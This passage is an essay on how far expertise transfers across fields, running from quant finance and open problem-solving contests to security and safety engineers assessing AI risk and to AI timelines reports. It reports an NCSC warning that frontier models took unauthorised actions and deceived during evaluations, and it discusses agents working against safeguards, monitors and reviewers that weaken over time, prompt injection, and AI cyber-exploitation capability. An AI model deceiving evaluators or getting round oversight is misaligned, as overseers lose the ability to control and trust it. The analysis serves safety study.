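The mathematics and computing carried over well. With the right correlation, a copula works for the defaults of two companies as it does for the deaths of two spouses, and programs that search for patterns don't depend on the subject. Newcomers had much more trouble knowing which quantities would stay stable when people reacted to the model. The price of an annuity hardly affects when a widow dies, but a rating agency's model affects which loans people make and buy.

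Two people told MacKenzie and Spears that they had used computer programs to find the highest-yielding securities that would still produce CDOs with large AAA tranches. High yields usually mean high risk, so they were searching for risks that the agencies' models missed. Demand for such CDOs made mortgages cheaper and helped to inflate house prices. The use of models that assumed few defaults and modest correlations therefore helped to cause many simultaneous defaults.

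The Black-Scholes formula prices options, which are rights to buy or sell shares at a fixed price. It treats share prices much as physicists treat a speck of dust moving at random in a liquid. After traders adopted it in the 1970s, option prices moved closer to its predictions. Then in 1987, many investors sold shares automatically under a strategy based on the formula. Their selling contributed to a crash that was almost impossible under the formula's assumptions.

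Economists knew part of this problem as the Lucas critique, after Robert Lucas. It holds that a relationship found in past data may break down when a government bases a policy on it, because people adjust. A physicist who skipped the economics literature could easily miss this, although McCauley reached a related conclusion from physics. He argues that physical laws can be discovered because they are the same at all times and places, which isn't guaranteed for markets. Renaissance may have reduced the problem by keeping its methods secret and, according to Bloomberg's *How Renaissance’s Medallion Fund Became Finance’s Blackest Box*, opening its main fund only to its roughly 300 employees. A pattern in prices is likely to last longer if few people trade on it, but the secrecy also prevents outsiders from checking which of the scientists' skills made the money.

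## Outsiders in open problem-solving contests

Open contests leave better records than a secretive fund like Renaissance, because the organisers know who entered and what the winning answer was. In 1714 the British Parliament offered up to £20,000 for a practical way to find a ship's longitude at sea. Isaac Newton, who advised the judges, insisted that only astronomy could provide one. John Harrison, a carpenter and clockmaker, solved the problem by building a clock that kept good time on a ship. He was an outsider to astronomy but knew a great deal about clocks. *Marginality and Problem Solving Effectiveness in Broadcast Search* (Jeppesen and Lakhani, 2009) uses his story to introduce a study of modern contests.

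### Posting a company's unsolved problems

InnoCentive grew out of the drug maker Eli Lilly and opened in 2001. Companies use it to post research problems that their own laboratories have failed to solve, sometimes after years of work. Its staff help each company write a two- to three-page statement of the problem, the criteria for a solution, the deadline and the prize. Anyone can enter. The company doesn't learn who the entrants are until it has picked a winner, and it pays only if a solution meets the criteria. Jeppesen and Lakhani call this method broadcast search.

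The study covered 166 problems that 26 firms posted between 2001 and 2005, with an average prize of about $30,000. More than 14,000 people opened at least one full problem statement, and the researchers had usable data on 12,786. Only 993 people submitted anything. The firms declared 49 problems solved, or 29.5 per cent, and gave prizes to 59 people. No comparable figure exists for how many the firms would have solved on their own with more time, but their scientists had already tried and failed to solve most of them.

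The researchers measured how far people were from their own field by asking them to rate the problem from 1 (inside their field of expertise) through 4 (at the boundary) to 7 (outside it). Each step away from the field raised the odds of a winning solution by 3.3 per cent. Taken literally, this gives someone at 7 about 22 per cent better odds than someone at 1 (1.033⁶ = 1.22). An earlier paper on the same contests, *The Value of Openness in Scientific Problem Solving* (Lakhani, Jeppesen and colleagues, 2007), reported a gain of 10 per cent for someone completely outside their field.

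The evidence for even this modest effect is weak. Only 39 of the 320 people in the analysis were winners. The unadjusted correlation between distance and winning was 0.09, not statistically significant, and the effect became clearer only after the researchers adjusted for other differences between entrants. It weakened again when they left out people who had worked in teams (p = 0.11). Entrants also rated the distance themselves, and the winners did so knowing they had won. A safer conclusion is that being outside the field was not much of a handicap for people who chose to enter.

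Most of them were not far outside it, with an average rating of 2.9, and 65 per cent had a PhD. They were not generalists either. The 2007 paper found that a firm was more likely to get a solution if its entrants had varied scientific interests as a group, but less likely if each entrant listed many interests. The contests seem to have worked by reaching many kinds of specialist.

### A concrete vibrator for frozen oil

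Jeppesen and Lakhani think outsiders can succeed because people look for solutions among the methods they already know. Specialists in one field tend to know the same methods, so one that is routine in another field may never occur to them.

In 2007 the Oil Spill Recovery Institute in Alaska wanted a way to empty barges of recovered oil after the mixture of oil and water had frozen into a thick mass. John Davis, a chemist at Illinois State University with no background in the oil industry, won $20,000 for his solution. He had once helped with a friend's concrete business, where workers used a vibrating tool to keep the concrete liquid while they poured it. Davis proposed lowering the tool into the oil on a long pole to make it flow so the crew could pump it out. He developed the idea within hours of seeing the problem, according to Hart Energy, a trade publisher. The institute's research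 manager said, "We would never have found this through our regular process."

The institute had already reduced the problem to keeping a thick liquid moving in the cold, so Davis didn't need to know how oil spreads at sea or what it does to wildlife. His useful experience came from outside chemistry, the subject he was trained in. In the experiments on transfer, people often failed to notice that a solution they knew would fit a new problem. Broadcasting a problem to hundreds of people makes this less of an obstacle, because only one of them has to notice.

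In the survey, 72.5 per cent of winners said their solution was based partly or fully on earlier work by themselves or others. One firm had consulted leading toxicologists about an odd result in a drug study without finding an explanation. A protein crystallographer, who studies the structure of proteins, explained it within weeks using methods common in her field.

### Programmers and antibody genes

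InnoCentive's problems are hard to compare because each company applies its own criteria, whereas a programming contest scores everyone on the same test. Lakhani, Boudreau and colleagues ran such a contest at Harvard on an immunology problem and described it in *Prize-based contests can provide solutions to computational biology problems* (2013).

Immune cells build their antibody genes by joining one segment from each of three shared sets. They add and delete DNA letters at the joins, and mutations change other letters. Researchers who read the finished gene want to know which three segments it came from. A typical experiment produces about 100,000 such genes, and the existing software was slow.

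The organisers removed all the biology from the problem. They told entrants that each string of letters combined three shorter strings, one from each of three known lists, with some letters inserted, deleted or changed. Entrants had to write a program that would identify the original strings. The organisers posted the problem on TopCoder, a website where programmers compete for money, with $6,000 in prizes and a two-week deadline. Of the 733 people who took part, 122 submitted code. None was a computational biologist, and only five said they worked in research and development or the life sciences.

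The organisers compared the entries with MegaBLAST, a general program from the US National Institutes of Health, and with a program that one of the organisers had written for this exact task.

| Program | Segments identified correctly | Time for a million genes |
|---|---|---|
| MegaBLAST | 72% | 15,623 seconds |
| Organiser's own program | 77% | 2,845 seconds |
| Best contest entries | 80% | 16 seconds |

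The last row combines the eight entries that reached 80 per cent accuracy with the three fastest entries, which may not be the same ones. Thirty entries were more accurate than MegaBLAST, and 16 were more accurate than the organiser's program. Mutations sometimes destroy the evidence of which segment a gene came from, which limits how accurate any program can be. The organiser's program was already near that limit, so even the best entries improved on its accuracy only slightly. Most of the gain was in speed, with the fastest entries running nearly 1,000 times as fast as MegaBLAST.

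Competitive programmers practise making programs run faster, so once the organisers had rewritten the problem, it was in the entrants' own field. The contest therefore isn't evidence that programmers can do immunology. The people who knew immunology had chosen a problem worth solving, worked out which details the programmers could ignore, and produced realistic test data with known answers. They kept some of that data hidden, since entrants will exploit any quirk in the data they can see. Lakhani and colleagues disclose that one author worked for TopCoder and another was its paid consultant, but anyone can download the prize-winning code and time it.

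*Advancing computational biology and bioinformatics research through open innovation competitions* (Blasco, Endres and colleagues, 2019) describes three more contests in which people from outside biology improved on established programs. In one, entrants had to group 100,000 antibody sequences by similarity. The original program needed 54.4 hours on one processor core, and the winning program needed 1.8 seconds. This comparison somewhat overstates the winner's contribution, because the organisers made the original about ten times as fast just by translating it into another programming language. But the winner had also noticed that some families of antibodies never belong in the same group, so the program could skip most of the comparisons. An immunologist might have known this already, but the winner could learn it from the data without studying immunology.

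### The pivot penalty

Studies of ordinary research careers have found the opposite of what InnoCentive's results suggest. In 2025 Hill, Yin and colleagues published *Adaptability and the Pivot Penalty in Science and Technology* in the journal Nature. They measured how far researchers had moved from their earlier work in millions of papers and patents. For papers, they compared the journals a new paper cites with the journals its author's earlier papers cited:

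pivot = 1 − cosine similarity of the two lists of journals.

The pivot is 0 if a researcher's new paper cites the same journals as their earlier papers, in the same proportions, and 1 if it cites none of those journals. If a biologist's earlier papers cited journals A and B equally, and the new one cites B and C equally, the pivot is 0.5.

A paper counted as a hit if it was among the 5 per cent most cited in its field and year. Of the papers with the smallest pivots, 7.4 per cent were hits, compared with 2.2 per cent of those with the largest. The penalty appeared in nearly every field and had grown over five decades. It also appeared when outside events such as the COVID-19 pandemic drew researchers into a new topic, so it isn't only due to researchers leaving work that was going badly.

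Citations are an imperfect measure, since specialists may overlook good work by someone they don't know. A referee's report, *Evaluation 1 of "Adaptability and the Pivot Penalty in Science and Technology"* (2025), praised the data but questioned the use of journals to represent fields and raised other explanations, including changes in what journals prefer and how long rewards take to arrive. These objections make the size of the penalty less certain, but they would have to be very strong to reverse a threefold difference.

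*The Costs of Early-career Disciplinary Pivots* (2026) found a penalty for changing fields as early as PhD admissions, where people who applied in a new discipline were less likely to get in. A recommendation letter from someone who had published in the new discipline seemed to remove about three quarters of this gap, which suggests that the disadvantage partly reflects how evaluators see outsiders. But the applicants who enrolled were also less likely to graduate. They were no more likely than other students to publish exceptional work, which is evidence against the idea that people who change fields fail more often but make up for it with a few exceptional successes.

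### How both findings can be true

A researcher who changes field has to find a question worth asking, learn what others have tried and persuade specialists that the answer matters. Davis didn't have to do any of this. The problem was already defined, the solution took him a few hours, and he could go back to chemistry afterwards.

People also chose which InnoCentive problems to attempt. On average, 241 people read each full problem statement and ten submitted a solution. A chemist with no ideas for a toxicology problem won't enter, so the outsiders who do are mostly those who think they have a method that fits. The results for women suggest this kind of self-selection. Women who read a problem were less likely than men to submit a solution, but those who submitted one were more likely to win. Only nine women won, however. Jeppesen and Lakhani suggest that women may have entered only when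 they were very confident, and warn that their finding about distance applies only to people who judged their own knowledge relevant.

The problems were also unusual. Firms don't post problems that their own chemists can solve with standard methods, so the posted problems are ones on which those methods have already failed. Someone with a different method therefore has a better chance than usual. A scientist who moves into a new field mostly meets problems on which the specialists' methods still work.

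### The arithmetic of selection

Suppose that 200 outsiders attempt a problem and each has a 1 per cent chance of solving it. If their chances are independent, the probability that at least one succeeds is

1 − 0.99²⁰⁰ = 0.87.

With 200 entrants, the organiser can be fairly confident of getting a solution, even though each entrant is 99 per cent likely to be wrong. The pivot penalty is also consistent with some outsiders succeeding. Of 200 papers by researchers who moved furthest from their earlier work, about four would be hits, compared with about 15 of 200 papers by researchers who stayed close to theirs. The chance of at least one hit among the outsiders' papers would still be about 99 per cent, so stories about brilliant outsiders would be common.

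The calculation assumes that each person succeeds or fails independently. If the 200 people use only 20 different approaches, and everyone with the same approach succeeds or fails together, the probability of a solution falls to 1 − 0.99²⁰, or 18 per cent. This may be why the variety of entrants' interests predicted success on InnoCentive, but the number of entries did not once the researchers controlled for variety.

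A contest also differs from a crowd forecast in that it keeps only the best answer instead of combining many people's answers. This works only if the organiser can recognise the best one. If 1 per cent of 10,000 proposals are correct, a test that passes every correct one and 2 per cent of the wrong ones would pass 100 correct proposals and 198 wrong ones. A proposal that passed would then have only about a 34 per cent chance of being correct. If the test passed only one in 10,000 wrong proposals, the chance would be 99 per cent. A reader who judges an outsider's argument only by whether it seems plausible is using a much less accurate test than either of these.

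Ideas from real crowds can have far lower odds of success. During the Deepwater Horizon oil spill in 2010, the public sent in about 123,000 ideas. Officials kept 470 after a first look, formally evaluated about 100 and used about 30, or one in 4,100, according to NOAA's *During the Chaos of Oil Spills, Seeking a System to Test Potential Solutions* (2016). InnoCentive's entrants did much better, but only 6 per cent of those who submitted a solution ever won.

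So a crowd's success is no reason to trust a member whose solution nobody has tested. Citing Harrison or Davis as a reason to believe another outsider is the same mistake as citing Renaissance as a reason to invest with another mathematician. Even a win is only a weak reason to trust the winner on the next problem. Nearly nine in ten of InnoCentive's winners won only once, though many may not have entered often.

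### Judging results without credentials

Because judging was blind, the companies could not accept or reject a solution based on who had sent it. They did not need to know entrants' credentials because they had better evidence of whether a solution worked. For 58 per cent of the problems, entrants had to provide experimental proof, such as the chemical the company wanted or detailed laboratory results. The rest required only a written solution, which company scientists who knew the problem well could compare with their criteria.

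Without such a test, it can be hard to tell whether anyone has succeeded. NASA used InnoCentive to seek a way to forecast bursts of particles from the sun, which can endanger astronauts. Bruce Cragin, a retired radio engineer, won $30,000 for a method that forecasts them up to 24 hours ahead "with 75 percent accuracy", according to NASA's *Success Story*. But if such bursts began on one day in 20, a forecaster who always said that nothing would happen would be right 95 per cent of the time. Judging the method would require knowing how many bursts it misses and how many of its warnings are false. The contest also drew only five entries, although 579 people considered the problem, according to Federal News Network's *Crowdsourcing Solar Flare Predicition* (2010).

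Entrants in a programming contest need automatic scores to improve their programs, and scoring requires an agreed measure of how good a solution is. Blasco and colleagues note that this requirement can limit the kinds of problem that suit such a contest. Many problems in computational biology have no agreed measure, and neither do many questions outside biology.

Mathematics is at the other extreme, because a computer can check a proof line by line. In 2024 AlphaProof, an AI system from Google DeepMind, solved three of the six problems from that year's International Mathematical Olympiad. It wrote its proofs in Lean, a programming language whose checker accepts a proof only if every step follows. By 2026, AI systems were finding computer-checked proofs for open research problems. An AI system has no degree or reputation, but it needs neither for a result like this. Someone who knows the subject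 still has to confirm that the statement Lean checked is the problem mathematicians had in mind.

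## Security and safety engineers judging AI risk

No test can show that a bank's software or a chemical plant is safe in the way that a computer can check a proof. Engineers have to work out how such a system could go wrong, then look for evidence that it won't. Security engineering and safety engineering both specialise in this. Security engineers assume that an intelligent attacker wants the system to fail. Safety engineers look for hazards in the whole system, including the people who run it, even if nobody means any harm. People trained in both fields now comment on AI.

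### Attackers and accidents

The security expert Bruce Schneier (2008), in *Inside the Twisted Mind of the Security Professional*, remembers opening an ant farm that came with a card instead of ants. The buyer wrote an address on the card, and the company posted the ants there. Schneier's friend was surprised that ants could come by post, but Schneier found it more interesting that the company would send live ants to anyone you named. He calls this habit of looking for ways to make things fail the security mindset, and contrasts it with most engineers' focus on making things work.

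An attacker is much harder to guard against than bad luck. Schneier's *Foreword to Security Engineering by Ross Anderson* compares ordinary reliable programming to programming Murphy's computer, and secure programming to programming Satan's. Suppose a filter stops 99 per cent of dangerous commands. If the commands are random mistakes, one in a hundred gets through. But an attacker who can make 200 independent attempts has an 87 per cent chance of getting at least one through, and an attacker who learns from each failure will do better still.

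Princeton CITP's *The Security Mindset and "Harmless Failures"* quotes Schneier's suspicion that the security mindset is far harder to teach than cryptography or safecracking. If he is right, a security engineer who turns to AI already has the harder part and can learn the rest. But he is speculating, and the experiments on transfer give reason to doubt that a habit of mind works well without subject knowledge.

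### Hazard analysis of an agent that deletes files

Safety engineers traditionally asked which part might break. The engineer Nancy Leveson developed a method, Systems-Theoretic Process Analysis (STPA), for systems that can fail even when every part works. Thomas (2024) gives the example of a spacecraft whose computer switches off the thrusters after touchdown. The legs vibrate as they unfold, and a sensor registers this as touchdown. The computer then switches off the thrusters in mid-air, and the lander crashes even though no part has broken.

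*STPA Handbook* (Leveson and Thomas, 2018) sets out four steps, and *Towards Verifiably Safe Tool Use for LLM Agents* (Doshi, Hong and colleagues, 2026) adapts them to AI agents, which are language models that can use tools such as email. The paper's example is an agent that manages a calendar, but it also mentions accidental file deletion as a risk that some developers accept. Suppose a company lets an agent delete old files from a shared drive.

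The analysts begin with the losses they want to prevent, such as the permanent loss of records the company needs. They then describe the hazards, which are system states that lead to a loss under bad enough conditions. Here the hazard is that a needed file has no restorable copy. The safety constraint is the reverse, that every needed file must always have one. If that constraint is violated, a further constraint requires the system to detect the missing copy and stop deleting.

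Next they draw the control structure, which shows who controls what and what information comes back. An employee instructs the agent and can stop it, and the agent sends delete commands to the drive. The drive returns file names and dates, and the agent sends the employee a summary. Every controller acts on some picture of what it controls. The agent might assume, for example, that a file nobody has opened for six months is no longer needed.

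The third step takes each command and asks how it could be unsafe. STPA always considers the same four possibilities.

| The delete command is... | Example |
|---|---|
| missing | The agent leaves old temporary files in place, the drive fills up, and the nightly backup fails |
| given when it shouldn't be | The agent deletes the only copy of last year's accounts |
| too early, too late or out of order | The agent deletes a folder before the backup has copied it |
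| stopped too soon or continued too long | The agent finishes its assigned folder and carries on into the next |

Finally, the analysts work out how each of these could happen. The file might look unused because the accountants open last year's accounts only for the annual audit. The employee might approve a summary that says "400 unused files" without listing them. Or the agent might delete 50 files a minute while an alert takes half an hour to reach anyone, so that 1,500 files are gone by then. In each case the software does what its designers intended, and the fault is in the design.

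The analysis should produce rules that software outside the agent can enforce. Doshi and colleagues sort actions into those the software always blocks, always requires, freely allows, or allows only after a person confirms them. The company might block the agent from deleting any file without a backup, require files to spend 30 days in a holding folder first, let the agent remove temporary files it made itself, and ask a person to confirm everything else. Asking about every file would be less safe, because people who get too many requests stop reading them. Government guidance quoted by Cybersecurity Dive likewise reserves human approval for actions where a mistake would do serious harm, including "deletion of critical records".

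For the calendar agent, Doshi and colleagues also wrote a formal model and had a program search every sequence of steps up to a set length. The program quickly found ways for private data to leak without the rules, but found none once the rules were in place. A program like this checks only for the losses that people thought to write down, so an agent that leaked medical appointments would have passed if Doshi and colleagues had forgotten to include privacy.

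Engineers have used STPA widely in aviation, and there is some evidence that it works in other fields. *Systematic Hazard Analysis for Frontier AI using STPA* (Mylius, 2025) describes a pilot study at Google in which two engineers applied it part-time for five months to the reliability of the company's services. They found defects, and finding them earlier would probably have prevented at least four major incidents. That judgment was made in hindsight, and we can't tell from the study how many of the defects another method would have caught.

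### Safety engineering inside an AI company

Carlucci, Fillingham and colleagues (2026), in *Exploring Systems-Thinking Approaches to Loss of Control Risk*, applied STPA and two related methods to a coding agent working inside an AI company. They had no access to a real company, so they described a typical one using public documents from companies such as Anthropic and OpenAI. They assumed the company already had monitoring, human code review and restrictions on what the agent could do, and asked which risks would remain.

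One hazard was that the safeguards might not match what the model can do. Using STPA, they identified a simple way this could cause harm, in which the order to stop the agent comes too late. The warning may sit in a queue, or the company's decision procedure may be slow. According to the public figures available, a person sees a flagged case about 30 minutes after the agent has finished.

The companies' published safety frameworks describe four important tasks without saying who does them, including assessing catastrophic risk and pausing a model that no longer seems safe. They name someone who can approve a model's internal use before a full audit is complete, but no one who can withdraw that approval. Carlucci and colleagues point out that the companies may have people in these roles whom the frameworks don't name.

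The last method is to look for safeguards that weaken through ordinary work. Staff remove monitoring rules that never catch anything, exceptions to the permissions accumulate, and the agent writes more code for the same number of reviewers. Each change may be sensible, but they all reduce safety. Suppose a monitor and a human reviewer each miss 10 per cent of dangerous changes, independently. One in a hundred then gets past both. If both miss rates triple to 30 per cent, nine in a hundred do.

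Nobody has confirmed that any of this happens at a real company, and other analysts might have drawn up a different list. Language models suggested many of the candidate scenarios. Carlucci and colleagues decline to rank the hazards by likelihood or severity because there is too little public information to estimate either. They also say that the method for finding gradual decline assumes that people and machines are doing their best. An agent trying to get around the safeguards would break that assumption, and the company would need security engineers as well.

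### What counts as a safety argument

Industries such as aviation attach specific obligations to the word "safety". One is the safety case, a structured argument, backed by evidence, that a system is acceptably safe for a particular use. Researchers have proposed that AI companies write safety cases too. Mylius objects that the companies' frameworks describe workshops, internal discussions and expert forecasts, but no systematic way to find hazards. A safety case based on the risks identified this way could address each of them convincingly and still omit an important one. Mylius says the safety engineer Heidy Khlaaf had already proposed in 2023 that AI developers use System-Theoretic Process Analysis (STPA) to study how a system's parts interact.

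The companies' frameworks are mostly about capability thresholds, which are levels of ability that trigger extra precautions. But a capability is not a hazard in the STPA sense, because whether it causes harm depends on the system around it. The ability to delete files is harmless on a drive with good backups and dangerous on one without them, and a test of the model alone can't show whether the backups exist. A safety engineer can notice this gap without knowing how a language model works, much as Baggerly and Coombes could see that a 194 per cent probability was wrong. The engineer has then shown that the company hasn't given good grounds for calling the system safe, but not that the system is dangerous.

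### The 2022 warnings about instructions and data

Security practitioners have made at least one good prediction about language models. For decades they had dealt with programs that treat data as instructions. The best-known case is SQL injection, in which text that a visitor enters on a website runs as a command on the site's database. In 2022 they warned that language models had a similar weakness, which they called prompt injection. Developers were putting their own instructions and other people's text into a single prompt and relying on the model to distinguish them.

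Four years later the weakness is still there. In *Prompt injection is not SQL injection (it may be worse)*, published by the UK's National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC) in December 2025, NCSC technical director David C explains why it is hard to remove. Programmers can stop SQL injection by sending data in a form that the database can never run as a command. A language model has no equivalent protection, because it processes the whole prompt as one stream of text and predicts what comes next. He thinks it very possible that nobody will ever fully fix the problem.

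Six security agencies, led by the Australian Signals Directorate (ASD), repeated the warning in May 2026 in *Careful adoption of agentic AI services*, which notes that agents inherit the weaknesses of the language models inside them. In July, ASD (2026) still listed prompt injection among the risks of agents. In August, the NCSC issued interim advice to restrict what agents can reach and keep people in charge of them, according to Infosecurity Magazine's *NCSC Urges Stronger Controls for Agentic AI Systems*. Developers can make the problem rarer and limit the damage. For example, David C recommends that a model reading a stranger's text should have no more privileges than one would give the stranger.

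Security experience helped practitioners spot prompt injection, but it also misled some of them about how to fix it. David C has noticed that many professionals who know web security assume prompt injection is much like SQL injection, which would mean that a complete fix exists. They had to learn how language models work before they could give good advice about it.

One correct warning is a short track record, and nobody seems to have counted the security warnings about AI that turned out to be wrong. The 2022 warning was also about whether a flaw existed, not how much harm it would do. David C fears a wave of breaches like the one SQL injection caused before websites adopted better defences, but being right about the flaw only modestly supports that forecast.

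### Claims about Mythos

Reviewers had a harder case to judge in April 2026, when Anthropic announced a model called Claude Mythos Preview. The company said the model was a leap forward in both finding and exploiting software flaws. It considered the model so dangerous that it first offered it to selected organisations, through Project Glasswing, to secure their own software. Sceptics thought Anthropic was exaggerating.

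Epoch AI's *Are Mythos' cyber capabilities overhyped?* (2026) reached a mixed verdict. It examined finding a flaw and working out how to exploit it separately, because a model may have improved at one far more than the other. On about 15 tests, mostly of exploitation, Mythos Preview was roughly seven months ahead of the trend, with a 90 per cent confidence interval of three to 13 months. OpenAI's GPT-5.5 was about three months ahead. Some sceptics had found the two models about equal, but they had used results from an early version of Mythos, or tests on which both models scored close to the maximum.

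The UK's AI Security Institute also found a clear improvement, especially in multi-step simulated attacks (*Our evaluation of Claude Mythos Preview's cyber capabilities*). But Quinn reports for the news site Digit that the institute's tests could not establish whether the model could do much against a well-defended system.

The evidence on finding flaws is harder to interpret. At 21 notable organisations, the number of serious flaws on record was 142 per cent above the 2025 level in April and 262 per cent above it in May. But Glasswing also came with up to $100 million of free use of the model, so some of the rise may reflect more searching. If a company spends $100,000 on an older model and finds 100 flaws, then spends $400,000 on a new one and finds 300, it has found three times as many but paid more for each. Even this wouldn't show that the new model is worse, since the first search may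 have found the easiest flaws. A fair comparison would give both models the same code and budget.

The maintainers of curl, widely used software for transferring data, could offer something close to that because they knew what earlier AI tools had already found in their code. Mythos Preview found one minor flaw and raised four false alarms. The lead maintainer saw no evidence that it did better than the earlier tools. But curl is among the most heavily checked software in the world, so the result is weak evidence about code that nobody has examined for years. Epoch AI concluded that Mythos Preview was very good at finding flaws, but so were earlier models, and its main advantage may be that it wastes less of people's time on false alarms.

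Anthropic's own figures support the point about false alarms. The company reported in May that it had used the model to scan more than 1,000 open-source projects, and that the model had rated 6,202 of the flaws it found as high or critical. Outside security firms had checked 1,752 of these. About 91 per cent were real, and 62 per cent were as serious as the model had rated them. So nearly a third of the real flaws were less serious than rated, which matters to a volunteer deciding what to fix first.

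In spring, Patrick Garrity, a researcher at VulnCheck, a company that tracks software flaws, found only 40 entries in the public flaw database that might be linked to Anthropic's researchers, and only one tied directly to Project Glasswing, according to The Register's *Anthropic's Project Glasswing CVE count is still guesswork*. Anthropic later opened a public ledger. After five months of Glasswing, VulnCheck called AI tools "incredibly valuable" for finding flaws but said that Anthropic's published figures did not add up and still covered only a small fraction of its findings.

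Flaws missing from the public records may still be real. VulnCheck had warned in June that machines were finding flaws much faster than people were checking, disclosing and repairing them. The reviewers knew that a discovery protects nobody until someone has confirmed the flaw, written a repair and installed it. Someone without security experience might have taken the number of flaws discovered as a measure of how much safer software had become. The reviewers could also compare Anthropic's published figures with public records. Anyone can repeat that comparison, so readers don't have to rely on the reviewers' reputations.

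### From a weakness to a catastrophe

The step from "this system has weaknesses" to "advanced AI will be catastrophic" is much longer. A well-known attempt to connect security with the larger danger is MIRI's *Security Mindset and Ordinary Paranoia* (2017), a fictional dialogue by the AI theorist Eliezer Yudkowsky between a philanthropist and a computer security professional. He argues that alignment, which means making an AI system pursue what people intend, requires the security mindset, and that ordinary paranoia, which means guarding against the attacks one can think of, isn't enough. For example, an ordinarily careful programmer might hide the file containing users' passwords. Storing only a scrambled version of each password is safer because it depends on fewer things going right. A thief who gets the file still can't easily read the passwords.

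The sequel, *Security Mindset and the Logistic Success Curve*, adds that the mindset matters most for new kinds of system. The builder of a simple website can look up the usual defences and use tested software, but someone building a very novel system, under pressures that push it towards failure, has to invent the defences. Yudkowsky thinks people trying to build a smarter-than-human AI are in the second position.

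The AI researcher Quintin Pope disagreed in *My Objections to "We're All Gonna Die with Eliezer Yudkowsky"* (2023). He describes the security mindset as the premise that intuitions from computer security are good guides to which alignment research is difficult or valuable. He sees little reason to believe it, because most fields are unlike computer security. Parents, for example, don't raise children as if defending a network. In *I believe the security mindset is inappropriate for AI*, a commenter who sided with Pope added that engineers can double a model's size or training data without disaster, whereas doubling a rocket's fuel in flight would make it explode.

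The rocket comparison shows that machine learning tolerates some large changes, but not that the resulting models can withstand someone trying to mislead them. Prompt injection is good evidence that they can't. A better reply to Pope's own argument is that security differs from other engineering because the opponent "thinks back". Pope accepts that a misaligned AI would be such an opponent, and that the security mindset would then be appropriate. But the training process that produces an AI has no aims of its own, and he thinks researchers should study how to train a system that isn't an opponent.

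Training might still behave somewhat like an attacker. Suppose an automatic test mistakenly gives full marks to one wrong answer in 1,000. A single random answer will rarely benefit from the mistake, but a process that tries 10,000 answers and keeps those with the highest marks will almost certainly find several that do, even without any malicious intent. Pope responds that modern models have already learned a great deal from human text, so they tend to draw sensible conclusions even from imperfect instructions. Experiments on AI training, rather than years of defending networks, are needed to show how far this remains true as models become more capable.

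Some defenders of Yudkowsky think Pope has the argument backwards. They say the case for the security mindset depends on separate claims that almost any goal gives a capable AI system reasons to seek resources, and that a system can understand what people want without caring about it. If so, an experienced security engineer's support adds little to the case, because the engineer has no special knowledge of those claims.

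The idea of AI as an opponent has since become less hypothetical. UK Defence Journal's *UK cyber agency warns over frontier AI behaviour* reports that on 4 August 2026 the NCSC warned about recent incidents in which advanced models had taken unauthorised actions and shown "human-like deceptive behaviour" during evaluations on the open internet. A company that deploys such a model has good reason to plan for the possibility that it will work against the safeguards.

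For a catastrophe to happen, though, a model would also need access to something that could do enormous harm, people would have to fail to stop it, and the damage would have to be irreversible. Security engineers can test whether a model can break into a particular network, and others can check their results by repeating the attempt. Safety engineers can examine whether a particular company could stop the model in time and identify what evidence the company has not provided. Their experience qualifies them to make these claims, but not to estimate the probability of human extinction, which also depends on how capable future systems become, what goals they pursue and how governments respond.

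Some safety engineers set similar limits on their own work. In *STAMP/STPA Informed Characterization of Factors Leading to Loss of Control*, Barrett, Bruvere and colleagues (2025) use STPA to trace how people could lose control of systems that contain AI. They say that their framework doesn't address alignment or whether anyone should train more capable models. They also write that it is an open question whether the framework would work for an AI at least as capable as humans, and that there can be no evidence on this yet.

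## Generalist analysts' reports on AI timelines, takeoff and power-seeking

Estimating the overall chance of an AI catastrophe requires combining evidence from many more fields than security and safety engineering. Several of the best-known attempts came from Open Philanthropy, which wanted to know how much of its money should go to the problem. Its analysts wrote long reports on when powerful AI will arrive, how fast it will then improve, and whether people will keep control of it.

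### Karnofsky's case for generalists

Karnofsky (2021), in *AI Timelines*, defended this approach while he was the foundation's co-chief executive. He put the chance of transformative AI, meaning AI powerful enough to bring about a qualitatively different future, at more than 10 per cent by 2036, about 50 per cent by 2060 and about two thirds by 2100. He admitted that no robust expert consensus supported these figures, though he knew of no such consensus against them.

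His argument starts from the number of fields involved. Comparing AI models with brains takes neuroscience, estimating what it costs to train them takes skill at fitting curves, and judging whether the world economy could grow by 30 per cent a year takes economics. This is hard to dispute, but it also means a generalist can make mistakes in several fields.

Karnofsky then argues that no established field or credential covers the whole question. This was fair in 2021, though it is less true now that forecasting groups and evaluators work on it full-time. A lack of specialists also doesn't make anyone else reliable. Karnofsky compares the work to forecasting elections or trading in markets, which take different skills from political science and economics. But election forecasters and traders get regular feedback, unlike people who forecast transformative AI for 2060.

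He also thinks relying only on AI researchers would be a mistake, since building a technology differs from forecasting it. He compares it to asking solar or oil companies to forecast climate change. In the persuasion tournament, AI specialists predicted AI progress better than superforecasters did, but not well enough to justify leaving the question to them alone.

His next premise is that there may be no time to wait for a field to form. If greenhouse gas emissions had begun to rise only recently and climate science did not exist, it would be a bad idea to wait decades for the science to develop before acting. Urgency is a good reason to act on an uncertain estimate, but it doesn't make the estimate more accurate.

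Finally, Karnofsky believes careful analysts can combine the parts of a forecast if specialists review each part and anyone can criticize the result. For example, machine learning researchers reviewed the foundation's report on biological comparisons, and economists reviewed its report on explosive growth. He also appeals to Cunningham's Law, the saying that the best way to get a right answer is to post a wrong one. *Red-teaming Holden Karnofsky's AI timelines*, an outside critique, found that his forecasts were reasonable given the reports and that credible experts had reviewed all but two of the reports.

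However, experts who review the pieces of the argument separately can miss a mistake in how they fit together. A neuroscientist can confirm an estimate of how much computation a brain performs without knowing whether it is relevant to the cost of training an AI. Karnofsky also accepts that the people best able to refute the argument may find it too silly to engage with. He hopes they will engage after more people take it seriously.

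### Cotra's biological anchors

In *Forecasting TAI with Biological Anchors* (2020), Ajeya Cotra used biological comparisons to estimate how much computation it would take to train a transformative AI system and when someone would be able to afford it.

She began with the brain. Her colleague Joseph Carlsmith had talked to neuroscientists and other experts and concluded that 10¹⁵ operations a second would probably be enough to do what a human brain does. A transformative system might need roughly that much to run, but training it would take far more, and nobody knew how much more. Cotra therefore used several comparisons, which she called anchors. One of the lowest was the computation a brain performs while a child grows into an adult:

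10¹⁵ operations a second × 10⁹ seconds (about 32 years) = 10²⁴ operations.

The highest anchor was all the computation that animals' nervous systems performed during evolution, about 10⁴¹ operations. Most of the others were based on how much data neural networks of different sizes need. Cotra weighted the anchors by how plausible she found them, which gave her a probability distribution for the amount of computation needed.

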